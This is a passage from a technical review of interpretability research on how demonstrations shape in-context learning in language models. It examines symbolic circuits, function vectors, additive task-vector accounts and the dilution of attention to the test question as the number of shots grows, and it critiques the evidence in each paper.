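If the circuit is present but weakly driven by a one-shot prompt, giving it the activations from a ten-shot prompt should make it work. Wessel paired each one-shot prompt with a ten-shot prompt that ended in the same demonstration and patched the activations of the circuit's heads from the longer prompt into the shorter one. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 17 to 88 percent on ABA and from 57 to 93 percent on ABB.

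She then patched activations from ten-shot prompts into zero-shot prompts such as "ks ^ ixe ^". These prompts give no rule, so accuracy here means how often the model follows the rule of the ten-shot prompt. Abstraction heads write at positions in the demonstrations, so they could not be patched, but patching 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, of the 208 heads in Gemma, raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent. Given the same test question, the model produced the first token or the second depending on whether the activations came from an ABA or an ABB prompt.

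These are the results for the ABA rule, in percent:

| Heads patched from a ten-shot prompt | Gemma, 1 shot | Gemma, 0 shots | Llama, 0 shots | Qwen, 0 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Induction | 70.5 | 31.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 |
| Induction, from a prompt with other tokens | 54.0 | 23.0 | 38.5 | 1.0 |
| Retrieval | 67.0 | 17.5 | 48.0 | 15.5 |
| All stages | 87.5 | 56.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
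| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The results for random heads show that not just any ten-shot activation will work. The shared test question is a harder problem, because the retrieval heads in the ten-shot run may already carry the answer token, and patching them could simply deliver it. Wessel argues against this that delivering the answer should have brought Gemma to its full 99 percent, and that retrieval heads alone achieve much less. Neither argument is strong, because a patch can deliver an answer imperfectly, and in Llama the retrieval heads alone do better at zero-shot than the induction heads.

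The row with other tokens is better evidence, because a prompt with entirely different tokens cannot supply the answer. Llama's induction heads work as well from such a prompt as from a matching one, so they must carry the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens. Gemma's heads also do this to a large extent. Qwen's heads hardly do it at zero-shot on ABA, though on ABB they raise accuracy from 2.5 to 26.5 percent. For Gemma at zero-shot, only the rise from 1 to 23 percent clearly comes from the rule, and some of the remaining rise may come from copying the answer.

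The patches also show only that ten-shot activations can raise accuracy on a short prompt. Wessel did not test whether putting one-shot activations into a ten-shot prompt lowers accuracy.

### A function vector with and without the retrieval heads

Function vectors can also activate the circuit, without any examples in the prompt. Wessel added up the average ten-shot outputs of 29 Gemma heads and injected the sum at layer 12 of new zero-shot prompts. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1 to 86 percent, whereas random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero. When she also disabled the nine retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13 percent, so the vector depends on them to produce the answer. When she disabled the seven induction heads instead, accuracy was 65 percent on ABA and unchanged on ABB, as expected if the vector mostly replaces their output.

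The drop to 13 percent is striking, but setting heads' outputs to zero can itself do damage. Wessel does not report a control in which nine other late-layer heads are set to zero after the same injection.

The vector also had to be 25 times its natural size. It raised accuracy to only 2 percent at natural size and 55 percent at ten times that size. At 100 times, accuracy fell to 21.5 percent, so too strong a signal can also do harm. These results are good evidence that the later layers can turn a strong enough push in this direction into the right answer. They are weaker evidence that demonstrations work by supplying such a push, since ten demonstrations reach 99 percent accuracy with head outputs of ordinary size.

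### Amplification or recruitment?

Whether examples strengthen old heads or recruit new ones partly depends on how high a head must score to count as already present. In Gemma's abstraction stage, L10H4 is the third-strongest head at ten shots, with a score of 1.72. At one shot it was outside the top five, so it scored at most 0.14. One could call it a new head or an old one whose score grew more than twelvefold.

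The same problem affects Yang, Li and colleagues' *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026). They looked for heads whose output, decoded into vocabulary, describes the task, such as "opposite" when the task is to give antonyms. As demonstrations accumulated, the number of such heads and the size of their outputs both rose, and on 14 of 17 tasks at least one of the two rose with accuracy. But a head counts only if a task word appears often enough among its top ten decoded tokens. A head that was weakly active all along would join the count once its output became clear enough, so amplification alone could explain the rising number.

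*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) gives some support for stable heads on other tasks. In Llama 2 7B, the heads with the largest causal effect on each task stayed consistent from 4 to 10 demonstrations, and the direction of the function vector settled down. (Whether single demonstrations simply add their shares to that vector is a separate question, which *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) takes up.)

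*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a clearer exception, in which models label sentences with made-up words such as "foo" and "bar". Reader heads in the upper layers find demonstrations of the same class as the test sentence and copy their labels, but they do this mostly when a gate is open. The gate is a direction in the residual stream at the last position that signals that some label has occurred twice in the prompt. Without that signal, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token and copy nothing useful. Accuracy is about 20 percent with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 percent with two and 96 percent with six.

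This is close to a stage switching on. It happens in the base version of Qwen 3-4B, where two of the reader heads, L28H0 and L29H11, are also among Wessel's top-ranked retrieval heads. The ABA task might hide this kind of switching, because every demonstration already contains a repeated token. That is speculation, but it is a reason not to extend the amplification account to all tasks. When Wessel checked a second task, letter-string analogies in Gemma, the top induction and retrieval heads again grew stronger, but the abstraction stage used different heads.

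Some models solve the ABA task without this circuit. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the two rules. These models developed abstraction heads but applied the rule by rotating the contents of the residual stream, without the other two kinds of heads.

### What would happen in a decline

Accuracy never falls in Wessel's experiments, but they stop at ten demonstrations, and Qwen3-8B's decline on number theory happened between 32 and 128. If more examples only strengthened the right circuit, accuracy would rise and then level off, perhaps because the signal stops growing. Gao and Gao found that one reader head gave 18 percent of its attention to matching demonstrations when there were six and 19 percent when there were nine, so the additional ones mostly divided up a fixed share.

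This account can explain a decline only if something else goes wrong. For example, the rule signal might weaken in long prompts. The induction heads would then have lower scores than at the peak, and injecting the function vector should restore accuracy. A lower score for one head would not be enough to show that the signal had weakened, because Qwen's strongest induction head loses half its score between two and ten demonstrations with no sign of harm.

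The examples might also strengthen a competing circuit. In an invented example, the right circuit adds 7 logits to the correct answer and a competitor adds 5 to a wrong one. If further examples raise these to 9 and 10, the model starts to answer wrongly even though the right circuit has become stronger. *Shared Lexical Task Representations* reports that some failures involve competing tasks, for instance when the demonstrations could be about either a product's maker or its country. When tasks compete, disabling the competitor should help more than boosting the right circuit.

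Alternatively, the induction heads might still carry the right rule, but the retrieval heads might no longer turn it into the right token. Strengthening the rule signal would then do little, as when Wessel injected the vector with the retrieval heads disabled. Patching activations from runs where performance peaks into runs where it has declined could help distinguish these cases.

Causal mediation scores could miss a competing mechanism. The contrast between ABA and ABB identifies heads whose output differs between the two rules. A head that always promotes the most recent answer would do the same under both, so its score for carrying the rule would be close to zero however much it reduced accuracy. Scoring heads one at a time can also hide changes in how they work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared patching one site at a time with patching two at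 once, and in 171 of 185 runs the predicted interaction between the sites was over ten times more visible with the joint patch. So every score in the known circuit could rise while accuracy falls.

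## The account in which examples add up to a task vector

In the amplified symbolic circuit, more examples make the same heads respond more strongly. This does not explain how the model combines several demonstrations into one signal at the last position. Perhaps each demonstration supplies a small task vector and the function-vector heads mix these vectors, so adding an example changes the mixture.

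### How information reaches the last position

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced which positions in a prompt need to exchange information. They worked mainly with Gemma 2-2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing a word, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport. To cut the connection from one position to another, they replaced the keys and values that the second position reads from the first with keys and values from a prompt of random words.

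The simplest circuit the researchers tried processes each demonstration separately. In the Peru prompt, information could flow from "Japan" to "Tokyo", and from "Peru" and the three capitals to the last arrow, but not between demonstrations. This circuit reached at least 85 percent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 percent on capitalization and country-to-capital. When the researchers restored some connections between demonstrations, the circuits reached at least 90 percent on all five tasks with ten demonstrations.

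Information passes between the demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the network (contextualization). The last position collects the results in the middle and upper layers (aggregation). Function-vector heads perform much of this aggregation.

The last position gathers information about the task rather than the specific words in the examples. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced what it reads with activations from other correct country-capital pairs, accuracy held up, but with mismatched pairs such as "France → London" it collapsed. The exception was the task of matching athletes to sports, where the model only needed to see that the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. The connections between demonstrations mostly carry information about the type of word to expect, and without it the model tends to copy something from the prompt.

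Communication between examples matters most when some are ambiguous. For instance, "put → put" fits both the past tense and copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model got 95 percent right, but the accuracy of the circuit without communication fell from 93 percent on the ordinary version to 56 percent. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values of the clear examples, such as "make → made", with those from a prompt that had only clear examples, and accuracy dropped drastically. Doing the same to the ambiguous examples had little effect. So a clear example helps because the model has processed it together with ambiguous ones.

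### Function-vector heads or induction heads?

An induction head in the strict sense would attend more to demonstrations whose input resembles the test question. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by giving the last position queries or keys from a different prompt for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. The heads might still match something simpler, such as the separator that comes before every answer.

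This agrees with the ablations by Yin and Steinhardt, in which few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads. When they compared the top 2 percent of heads on each measure, the two lists shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and 5 to 15 percent in the others. Function-vector heads also sit slightly deeper in the network than induction heads. But in most models they score higher on the induction measure than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so the effects of one kind are easily mistaken for those of the other. In the first ablations, Yin and Steinhardt did not yet spare the top heads of the other kind, and disabling induction heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads. As they disabled more heads, the damage approached that from disabling function-vector heads, probably because the two lists shared more and more heads.

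Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, so they did not pick the heads to suit the test tasks. But all their prompts had ten demonstrations, and induction heads could matter more with one or with a hundred.

Text classification may work differently. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that encodes each text, merges it with its label, and then copies labels from demonstrations whose text resembles the test text. Most of the evidence comes from comparing representations, but the researchers also cut connections in Llama 3 8B. Cutting those between the labels of four demonstrations and the last position lowered accuracy from 68.6 to 58.3 percent. This was still above the zero-shot accuracy of 50.7 percent, so some of the benefit of demonstrations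 must come through another route.

The results probably disagree because the tasks differ. Every country has the same relation to its capital, so it makes little difference which demonstrations an attention head attends to. In classification, the label of a similar text is useful evidence about the label of the test text. The evidence for the additive account comes from tasks like naming capitals and forming past tenses, but many of the reported declines are in classification, so the account may not explain them.

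### A weighted sum of demonstrations

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests the additive idea directly, again mainly in Gemma 2-2B. Whereas Todd and colleagues averaged head outputs over many prompts, this paper defines a function vector $v(p)$ for each prompt $p$ as the sum of the heads' outputs on that prompt alone.

To isolate the share of demonstration $i$, the researchers masked attention so that the last position could read only that demonstration and the test question. The sum of the same heads' outputs in this masked run is the vector $v_i$. They then looked for weights that rebuild the full vector:

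$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

The weights come from a least-squares fit over a batch of prompts, with one weight for each prompt position, shared across the batch. With three and five demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the real vector was at least 0.925 on each of ten tasks. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875.

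Some of this follows from how attention works. Suppose a head puts attention $A_i$ on demonstration $i$ and $A_q$ on the test question, and let $u_i$ and $u_q$ be the average value vectors it reads there. Ignoring other tokens, its output (before the head's output matrix, which is linear) is $\sum_i A_i u_i + A_q u_q$. Under the mask, if the attention scores stay the same, it becomes

$$\frac{A_i u_i + A_q u_q}{A_i + A_q}$$

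The full output of one head is close to a weighted sum of its masked outputs. But the fit uses one weight per position, shared across 20 heads and every prompt, even though each head divides its attention differently and the scores depend on the prompt. The formula doesn't guarantee that shared weights will work.

As a control, the researchers tried to rebuild each function vector from the demonstrations of *other* prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80, so most of the fit reflects what all demonstrations of a task have in common, and only the remainder depends on the particular examples. The fit disappeared when the researchers scrambled the dimensions of the vectors.

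To test whether the rebuilt vector also works, the researchers added it to zero-shot prompts and compared the resulting accuracy with that from the real function vector. The slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* report that the rebuilt vector recovered at least 97 percent of the real one's accuracy. The researchers used the best layer and strength for each vector, so the test compares their directions and gives little evidence about whether the sum has the right length.

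A small invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Take the demonstrations "put → put", "make → made" and "let → let", and describe each vector by two numbers, its support for the past tense and its support for copying. Let the ambiguous examples have $v_1 = v_3 = (1, 2)$ and the clear one $v_2 = (2, 0)$. If later examples get more weight,

$$0.2\,(1,2) + 0.3\,(2,0) + 0.5\,(1,2) = (1.3,\ 1.4)$$

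and copying narrowly wins. If the weight moves to the clear example,

$$0.1\,(1,2) + 0.8\,(2,0) + 0.1\,(1,2) = (1.8,\ 0.4)$$

and the past tense wins easily, although none of the three vectors has changed.

The fitted weights move in much the same way. These are for five-shot past-tense prompts in which only the second and fourth examples are clear:

| | 1 | 2 (clear) | 3 | 4 (clear) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
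| Demonstrations can't read each other | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the intact model, the last example contributes almost nothing. (The published weights for ordinary tasks are less reliable. The same five numbers appear for two different tasks, once for the intact model and once for the other condition, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.)

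### Where the attention goes

On ordinary tasks, when demonstrations can't read each other, the function-vector heads favor the most recent ones. Communication between demonstrations removes most of this bias in longer prompts. One measure is the center of attention, the average position of the examples weighted by the attention they get. For country to capital:

| | 3 shots | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
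| Demonstrations can't read each other | 2.18 | 3.28 | 5.98 |
| Intact model | 2.16 | 3.08 | 5.44 |
| Perfectly even attention | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.50 |

With ten demonstrations, the intact model spreads its attention almost evenly across them, so the shift "toward earlier examples" is the loss of a preference for late ones. The shift is not universal. On English to French, the center of attention moves only from 6.04 to 5.91 with ten demonstrations, and with three, communication pushes attention slightly later on four of the five ordinary tasks.

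On ambiguous tasks, the model focuses more of its attention on the clear examples when information can pass between examples. In one set of ten-shot past-tense prompts with three clear examples, those three got 61 percent of the attention in the intact model and 32 percent when information couldn't pass between examples. Both figures are for ten shots, so they don't show that this focus gets stronger as examples accumulate.

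To compare shot counts, the researchers report normalized entropy,

$$\hat H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

where $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the attention on examples. It equals 1 when attention is even and 0 when a single example gets all of it. For the intact model on these past-tense prompts, it rises from 0.848 with three examples to 0.881 with ten, which looks like weaker selection. But the measure itself shifts with $n$. If the clear examples always got 64 percent of the attention (one clear example out of three, then three out of ten), $\hat H$ would rise from about 0.82 to 0.89. The model may be just as selective at both shot counts.

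Clear examples attract more attention than ambiguous ones, even when they can't attend to the other examples. This difference disappears if the researchers replace the clear examples' keys with those of ambiguous examples. The query at the last position also matters, and on most ambiguous tasks its preference for clear examples comes from the demonstrations. On one such task, injecting the function vector into zero-shot prompts gave 52 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 39 percent when the query came from a prompt with a different test question, and to 19 percent when it came from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations.

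### Routing and values

Communication between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing the queries and keys (the routing) or by changing the values. To separate these effects, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* combines activations from two runs, one in which demonstrations can read each other and one in which they can't. Let $F(QK, V)$ be the accuracy the function vector produces on zero-shot prompts, with 1 for activations from the intact run and 0 for the other. The effect of routing is its average benefit under both kinds of values:

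$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The effect of the values, $\phi_V$, is defined the same way with routing and values swapped, and the two effects add up to the total gain, $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$. Suppose accuracy is 40 percent with neither change, 60 with only new routing, 38 with only new values, and 55 with both. Then $\phi_{QK}$ is 18.5 points and $\phi_V$ is −3.5. In this example, communication raises accuracy by 15 points overall, but would raise it by 20 if it changed only the routing.

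The experiments covered six Gemma and Llama models, with 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations. On ambiguous tasks, routing added at least five points in 146 of 180 settings. Values added that much in 56 settings and were the only contributor in 3. In 48 of the 90 settings with ordinary tasks, neither added as much as five points. Better routing therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the gain is often small.

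The values can help or hurt, and they change more in longer prompts. With routing held fixed on ordinary tasks, the function vectors built from the two kinds of values typically had a cosine similarity above 0.9 at three shots, and the similarity dropped steadily at five and ten. This is the closest the account comes to a mechanism for decline, because the change grows with the number of examples and sometimes lowers accuracy. But the researchers did not show that the harm grows as the change does, and they say that the geometry alone can't explain when new values help or hurt.

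### Larger shot counts and other directions

The many-shot check of additivity went up to only 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models. In the intact models, $R^2$ was between 0.69 and 0.84. The lowest value was for capitals in Gemma 2-9B, and vectors from the wrong prompts often did at least as well in the control experiment. Yet the rebuilt vector for capitals in that model produced 12 percent *higher* accuracy than the real one. On the ambiguous past tense, the rebuilt vector recovered 82 percent of the real vector's accuracy in the 9B model and 88 percent in the 2B model. Additivity seems to hold more loosely at 20 shots, and a vector's fit is a poor guide to the accuracy it produces.

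The evidence in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* that the function vector settles down comes from neighboring shot counts, such as 4 and 5, whose vectors have a cosine similarity that approaches 1. Any running average would do this. If $\bar v_n$ is the plain average of $n$ example vectors, then

$$\bar v_{n+1} = \bar v_n + \frac{v_{n+1} - \bar v_n}{n+1}$$

and the eleventh example moves it only an eleventh of the way toward itself. Small steps between neighbors therefore don't prove that the vector has settled, since many small steps in one direction could still take it a long way between 10 and 100 examples.

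*Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (Dutta, Ansari and Das, 2025) extracted task vectors from prompts with 10 to 100 demonstrations. Each demonstration states a fact about an ordering, such as 1 < 2, and the model judges new pairs. The paper plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbors together. Up to about 30 demonstrations, the vectors for each number of demonstrations formed a separate cluster. The clusters began to merge at about 40 demonstrations for "less than" and about 60 for divisibility. This suggests that the vectors converge, but distances in t-SNE plots are unreliable, so confirming it would require measuring the vectors' similarity in the original space.

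Dutta and colleagues explain the convergence with a theorem that extra demonstrations stop adding information once they outnumber the model's embedding dimensions. That can't be why clusters merge at 40 or 60 demonstrations, because even Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. They also report that Gemma 2 and Qwen2-Math became less accurate with more demonstrations when the numbers were in binary. But every question after $k$ demonstrations involves a number above $k$, so the questions changed along with the number of demonstrations.

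Demonstrations also affect the model at positions other than the last. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which names of fruit occupy the points of a hidden grid. The model sees a random walk from neighbor to neighbor, plus a few worked moves, and must name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration is a complete problem like this with the fruits rearranged. Accuracy rose with up to 32 demonstrations, gradually leveling off.

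A linear probe could recover the grid from the activations equally well at every shot count, but a probe trained at one count did worse at others because the demonstrations had moved the representation of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues call the average displacement the shot vector. They measure it at the fruit names in the test problem and show that it differs from the task vector. The shot vector is nearly orthogonal to the subspace that encodes the grid, but that is weak evidence by itself, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal to so small a subspace. Erasing the grid information, compared with erasing a random subspace, lowered the probability of the right answer more with demonstrations than without, which is a better reason to take the shift seriously. Demonstrations seem to help the model use what it already represents about the test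 problem, and a sum of vectors at the last position leaves this out.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe a different kind of sum. They trained small transformers on synthetic sequences, such as rolls of biased dice, where each task is one die. After $t$ tokens, the residual stream in the middle layers is approximately

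$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_{k} \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ is an average over all tasks, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are nonnegative, sum to one, and roughly match the probability of each task given the sequence so far. As the sequence gets longer, the weight moves to the true task. For tasks outside the training set, the models use a nearly orthogonal subspace instead.

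Here the weights belong to tasks, while in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* they belong to examples, which changes the effect of adding more examples. Suppose two tasks start out equally likely and every demonstration is three times as likely under the right one. The probability of the right task is 75 percent after one demonstration and 96 percent after three. If each demonstration instead contributed a fixed vector that was 75 percent right, the average would stay at 75 percent however many were added. Evidence can then accumulate only if the demonstrations strengthen one another's vectors or later layers turn the constant 75 percent into a more confident answer. Yan and colleagues find some similar geometry in pretrained language models, including weights that track evidence about a persona, but their detailed results are for the small transformers.

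### A plateau but no decline

If the heads average vectors from similar demonstrations, accuracy should level off once the average points in the right direction. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* suggests this as an untested explanation for saturation. Cho and colleagues similarly suggest that, in classification, new demonstrations increasingly resemble old ones. In a sentiment example they plotted, a second demonstration greatly changed how the heads would distribute attention, while a sixteenth hardly did.

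Averaging alone doesn't explain why accuracy would fall. If the new examples are as good as the old ones, their average should become steadier. Accuracy could fall if the later examples are worse, as when a researcher picks the most similar ones first, if the routing begins to favor misleading examples, or if the values drift. The function vector might also stay good while the answer gets worse, either because the test question receives less attention or because something goes wrong in later layers.

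A researcher could narrow down why accuracy falls by taking one function vector from a prompt at peak accuracy and another from a longer prompt where accuracy has fallen, then injecting each into the same zero-shot prompts. If the vector from the longer prompt works just as well, its direction is not the problem. This test would be simple for capitals and past tenses, but someone would first have to find a decline on those tasks. Qwen3-8B's decline on number theory involves solutions many tokens long, and the model computes a new function vector at every token. The vector at the end of the prompt could therefore work well even if the solution goes wrong at a later step.

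## The explanation from attention drawn away from the test question

Each head distributes a fixed total of attention, so extra demonstrations could take some of it away from the test question. The model would then represent the task better but the question worse, even if every demonstration were correct and relevant.

### Splitting a head's output in two

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, separated what a head takes from the test question from what it takes from the demonstrations. Consider the position where the model produces its answer. Let $s_i$ be the head's score for token $i$, and $v_i$ that token's value vector. Let $Z_D$ be the sum of $e^{s_i}$ over all demonstration tokens, and $Z_T$ the same sum over the tokens of the test question. Before the output matrix, the head's output is

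$$o = \frac{\sum_{i\in D} e^{s_i}v_i + \sum_{j\in T} e^{s_j}v_j}{Z_D + Z_T}$$

Multiplying and dividing each sum by its own total gives

$$o = (1-\lambda)\,o_T + \lambda\,o_D, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z_D}{Z_D+Z_T}$$

Here $o_T$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the test question, and $o_D$ is what it would output if it attended only to the demonstrations. Each new demonstration adds to $Z_D$, so $\lambda$ rises unless the scores change.

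Yuan and colleagues were re-examining an argument by Dai and colleagues from 2023 that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. Fine-tuning a linear layer changes its output from $xW_0$ to $xW_0 + x\,\Delta W$. To get attention into the same form, Dai and colleagues dropped the softmax. For a query vector $q$, with the keys and values of the test question in $K_T$ and $V_T$ and those of the demonstrations in $K_D$ and $V_D$, this leaves

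$$q K_T^\top V_T + q K_D^\top V_D$$

The left term is the zero-shot output, and $K_D^\top V_D$ corresponds to $\Delta W$. In this version, more demonstrations add to the right term and leave the left term unchanged, so they take no weight away from the test question. We would therefore expect more examples to help, just as more training data usually does. In softmax attention, demonstrations do take weight away from the test question, because of the denominator $Z_D + Z_T$, which this version removes along with the softmax.

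Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose each demonstration adds 0.5 to $Z_D$ and the test question has $Z_T = 2$:

| Shots | $Z_D$ | $\lambda$ | Share left for the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

To keep the question's share at its 4-shot level with 100 shots, $Z_T$ would have to grow from 2 to 50. That is a factor of 25, so the score of every question token would have to rise by $\ln 25$, or about 3.2. Going from $k$ to $k'$ similar demonstrations always requires a rise of $\ln(k'/k)$, whatever values replace the 0.5 and the 2.

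This could also explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss on MATH kept improving while its accuracy fell. The model can take wording and notation from the demonstrations, so a high $\lambda$ does little harm to predicting those, but the numbers in an equation have to come from the problem itself. Yuan and colleagues also saw this model's accuracy fall on five of the seven MATH subjects, but they couldn't measure its attention because the model is closed.

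### The dispersion theorem

There is a mathematical reason to expect attention to thin out. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, start from a head whose scores all lie between a minimum and a maximum that differ by $\delta$. With $n$ tokens, the largest possible numerator is $e^{\max}$ and the smallest possible denominator is $n\,e^{\min}$, so every weight satisfies

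$$\alpha_i \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

They then prove that $\delta$ stays below a fixed bound at any prompt length if the transformer has a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and a softmax over the whole prompt. Every attention weight must therefore shrink toward zero as the prompt grows.

But the prompt can get very long before the theorem forces a head to spread out its attention. Veličković and colleagues fed Gemma 2B a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found that $\delta$, the spread in a head's scores, ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads, with an average of 5.7. At that length, a head with the average spread can give a single token at most about 7 percent of its attention, while a head with a spread of 14.78 could give one token more than 99 percent. So the theorem doesn't rule out a few heads staying sharply focused on the test question at any shot count tested so far. The required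 rise of 3.2 would be hard for a typical head to achieve, because it is more than half of the head's range of scores.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give a bound that depends on close competitors. If $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of the one the head needs, that token gets at most

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

If 100 demonstrations each contain one token that scores within 2 points of the needed token, the needed token can get at most about 7 percent of the attention. Few-shot prompts are likely to contain such close-scoring tokens because the demonstrations have the same format as the test question. To guarantee the needed token a fixed share in the worst case, its lead in score has to grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The $\ln 25$ calculation is one case of this rule.

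Bansal and colleagues also planted a bug in a code repository and varied how much surrounding code the model saw, from 5 lines to 10,000. Qwen3 models became much less accurate at finding and fixing the bug as the amount of code grew. On other long-document tasks, they briefly trained only the matrices that compute the query vectors on the prompt, leaving its stored keys and values unchanged. Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on one set of tasks and 14.1 on another. This suggests that the stored keys and values already contained the needed information but the original queries didn't retrieve it, though training on the prompt could have helped in other ways.

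### Sharper attention is only part of the solution

In the most careful follow-up, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (November 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens, then had them look up facts in much longer texts. In the model with ordinary full attention, the mean entropy of the attention weights rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. This is roughly equivalent to going from spreading attention evenly over 85 tokens to spreading it evenly over 1,200.

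Hu and colleagues then sharpened attention without retraining by multiplying the query vectors by a factor that grows slowly with position (about 1.14 at 32,000 tokens). On a lookup task with several similar facts, accuracy at that length rose from 4 to 97 percent. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, accuracy rose only from 5 to 18 percent, compared with 54 percent at the training length. Dilution was clearly a large part of the problem on the lookup task, but apparently not on the chain task.

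The paper also compares two sparse models that each select a fixed number of text blocks to attend to, which keeps entropy nearly constant as the text grows. HiLS still found a single fact every time at 32,000 tokens, while Native Sparse Attention's accuracy fell from 89 percent at 8,000 tokens to 25 percent at 32,000. At 64,000 tokens, Native Sparse Attention ranked the right block first in only 10 percent of cases, even if a success in any layer counted. Its attention stayed concentrated but went to the wrong place, so a drop in accuracy can come from where a head's attention goes as well as from how much attention it has to spare.

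*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also attributes failures in long prompts to dispersion. It studies models that search a growing set of documents, and tries both sharper and sparser attention as remedies. But in all these experiments the model has to find something far back in the prompt. In a many-shot prompt, the test question comes last, right next to the answer, so heads that favor nearby tokens can find it easily. Hu and colleagues also tested far beyond the training length, which most many-shot experiments don't do. This work shows that dilution can cause failures, but we need evidence from many-shot prompts to know whether it causes the declines there.

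### What happened in many-shot prompts

The direct evidence is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are old. Yuan and colleagues used LongChat-7B, a 2023 model with a context window of 32,000 tokens. They invented a task so that the model couldn't have memorized the answers in training. The task, CountA, asks how many times the letter A appears among five candidates. As demonstrations accumulated, the tokens of the test question received less attention on average.

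They then kept the number of demonstrations at 100 and added blank spaces after each one. As they added more spaces, attention to the question and accuracy both fell. The test is clever because spaces contain no misleading content. But the spaces also move the demonstrations further from each other and from the question, and make the prompt longer and stranger. Yuan and colleagues say the result confirms their hypothesis, which is too strong. A better control would add the same spaces but block all attention to them. If accuracy recovered, competition for attention would be the cause. If it didn't, position would be a more likely cause.

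The proposed remedy, FocusICL, masks the demonstration tokens with the lowest attention scores and splits the demonstrations into batches that can't attend to each other. Each batch gets position numbers that put it directly before the test question. Each attention head computes one output per batch and averages the outputs, weighting each by the sum of its batch's exponentiated attention scores.

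Every batch includes the test question, so $Z_T$ counts once per batch in this average. With 100 demonstrations in 25 batches of 4, the invented $Z_T$ of 2 becomes 50, and $\lambda$ returns to 0.5. If the scores themselves stay the same, batching has the same effect as adding $\ln 25$ to every question token's score.

The table gives average percent accuracy on five benchmarks, with 80 to 448 demonstrations depending on the task. The middle column uses the number of demonstrations that worked best on a validation set.

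| Model | All demonstrations | Best number | FocusICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 51.28 | 52.04 | 56.06 |
| Vicuna-7B | 59.23 | 59.87 | 62.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.10 | 82.48 | 83.11 |

FocusICL helps all three models, but it hardly had a decline to repair. On LongChat, using fewer demonstrations gained less than a point, so the extra ones had cost very little, and most of FocusICL's gain of 4.8 points must come from somewhere else. On Llama 3, using fewer demonstrations already gave about two thirds of the gain. (Dilution could also hold accuracy back while the curve is still rising, so this doesn't refute the explanation.)

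Some of the paper's control experiments are hard to reconcile with its diagnosis. On CountA, masking the 40 percent of tokens with the least attention raised LongChat's accuracy from 79.0 to 85.7 percent. Masking a random 40 percent lowered it to 35.0 percent, and masking the 40 percent with the most attention lowered it to zero, with the model just repeating the word "nobody". If accuracy depended on the question's share of attention, masking the tokens with the most attention should have helped most, provided the mask spared the question, because it frees the most attention. Instead, only masking the tokens with the least attention helped, even though it frees little attention.

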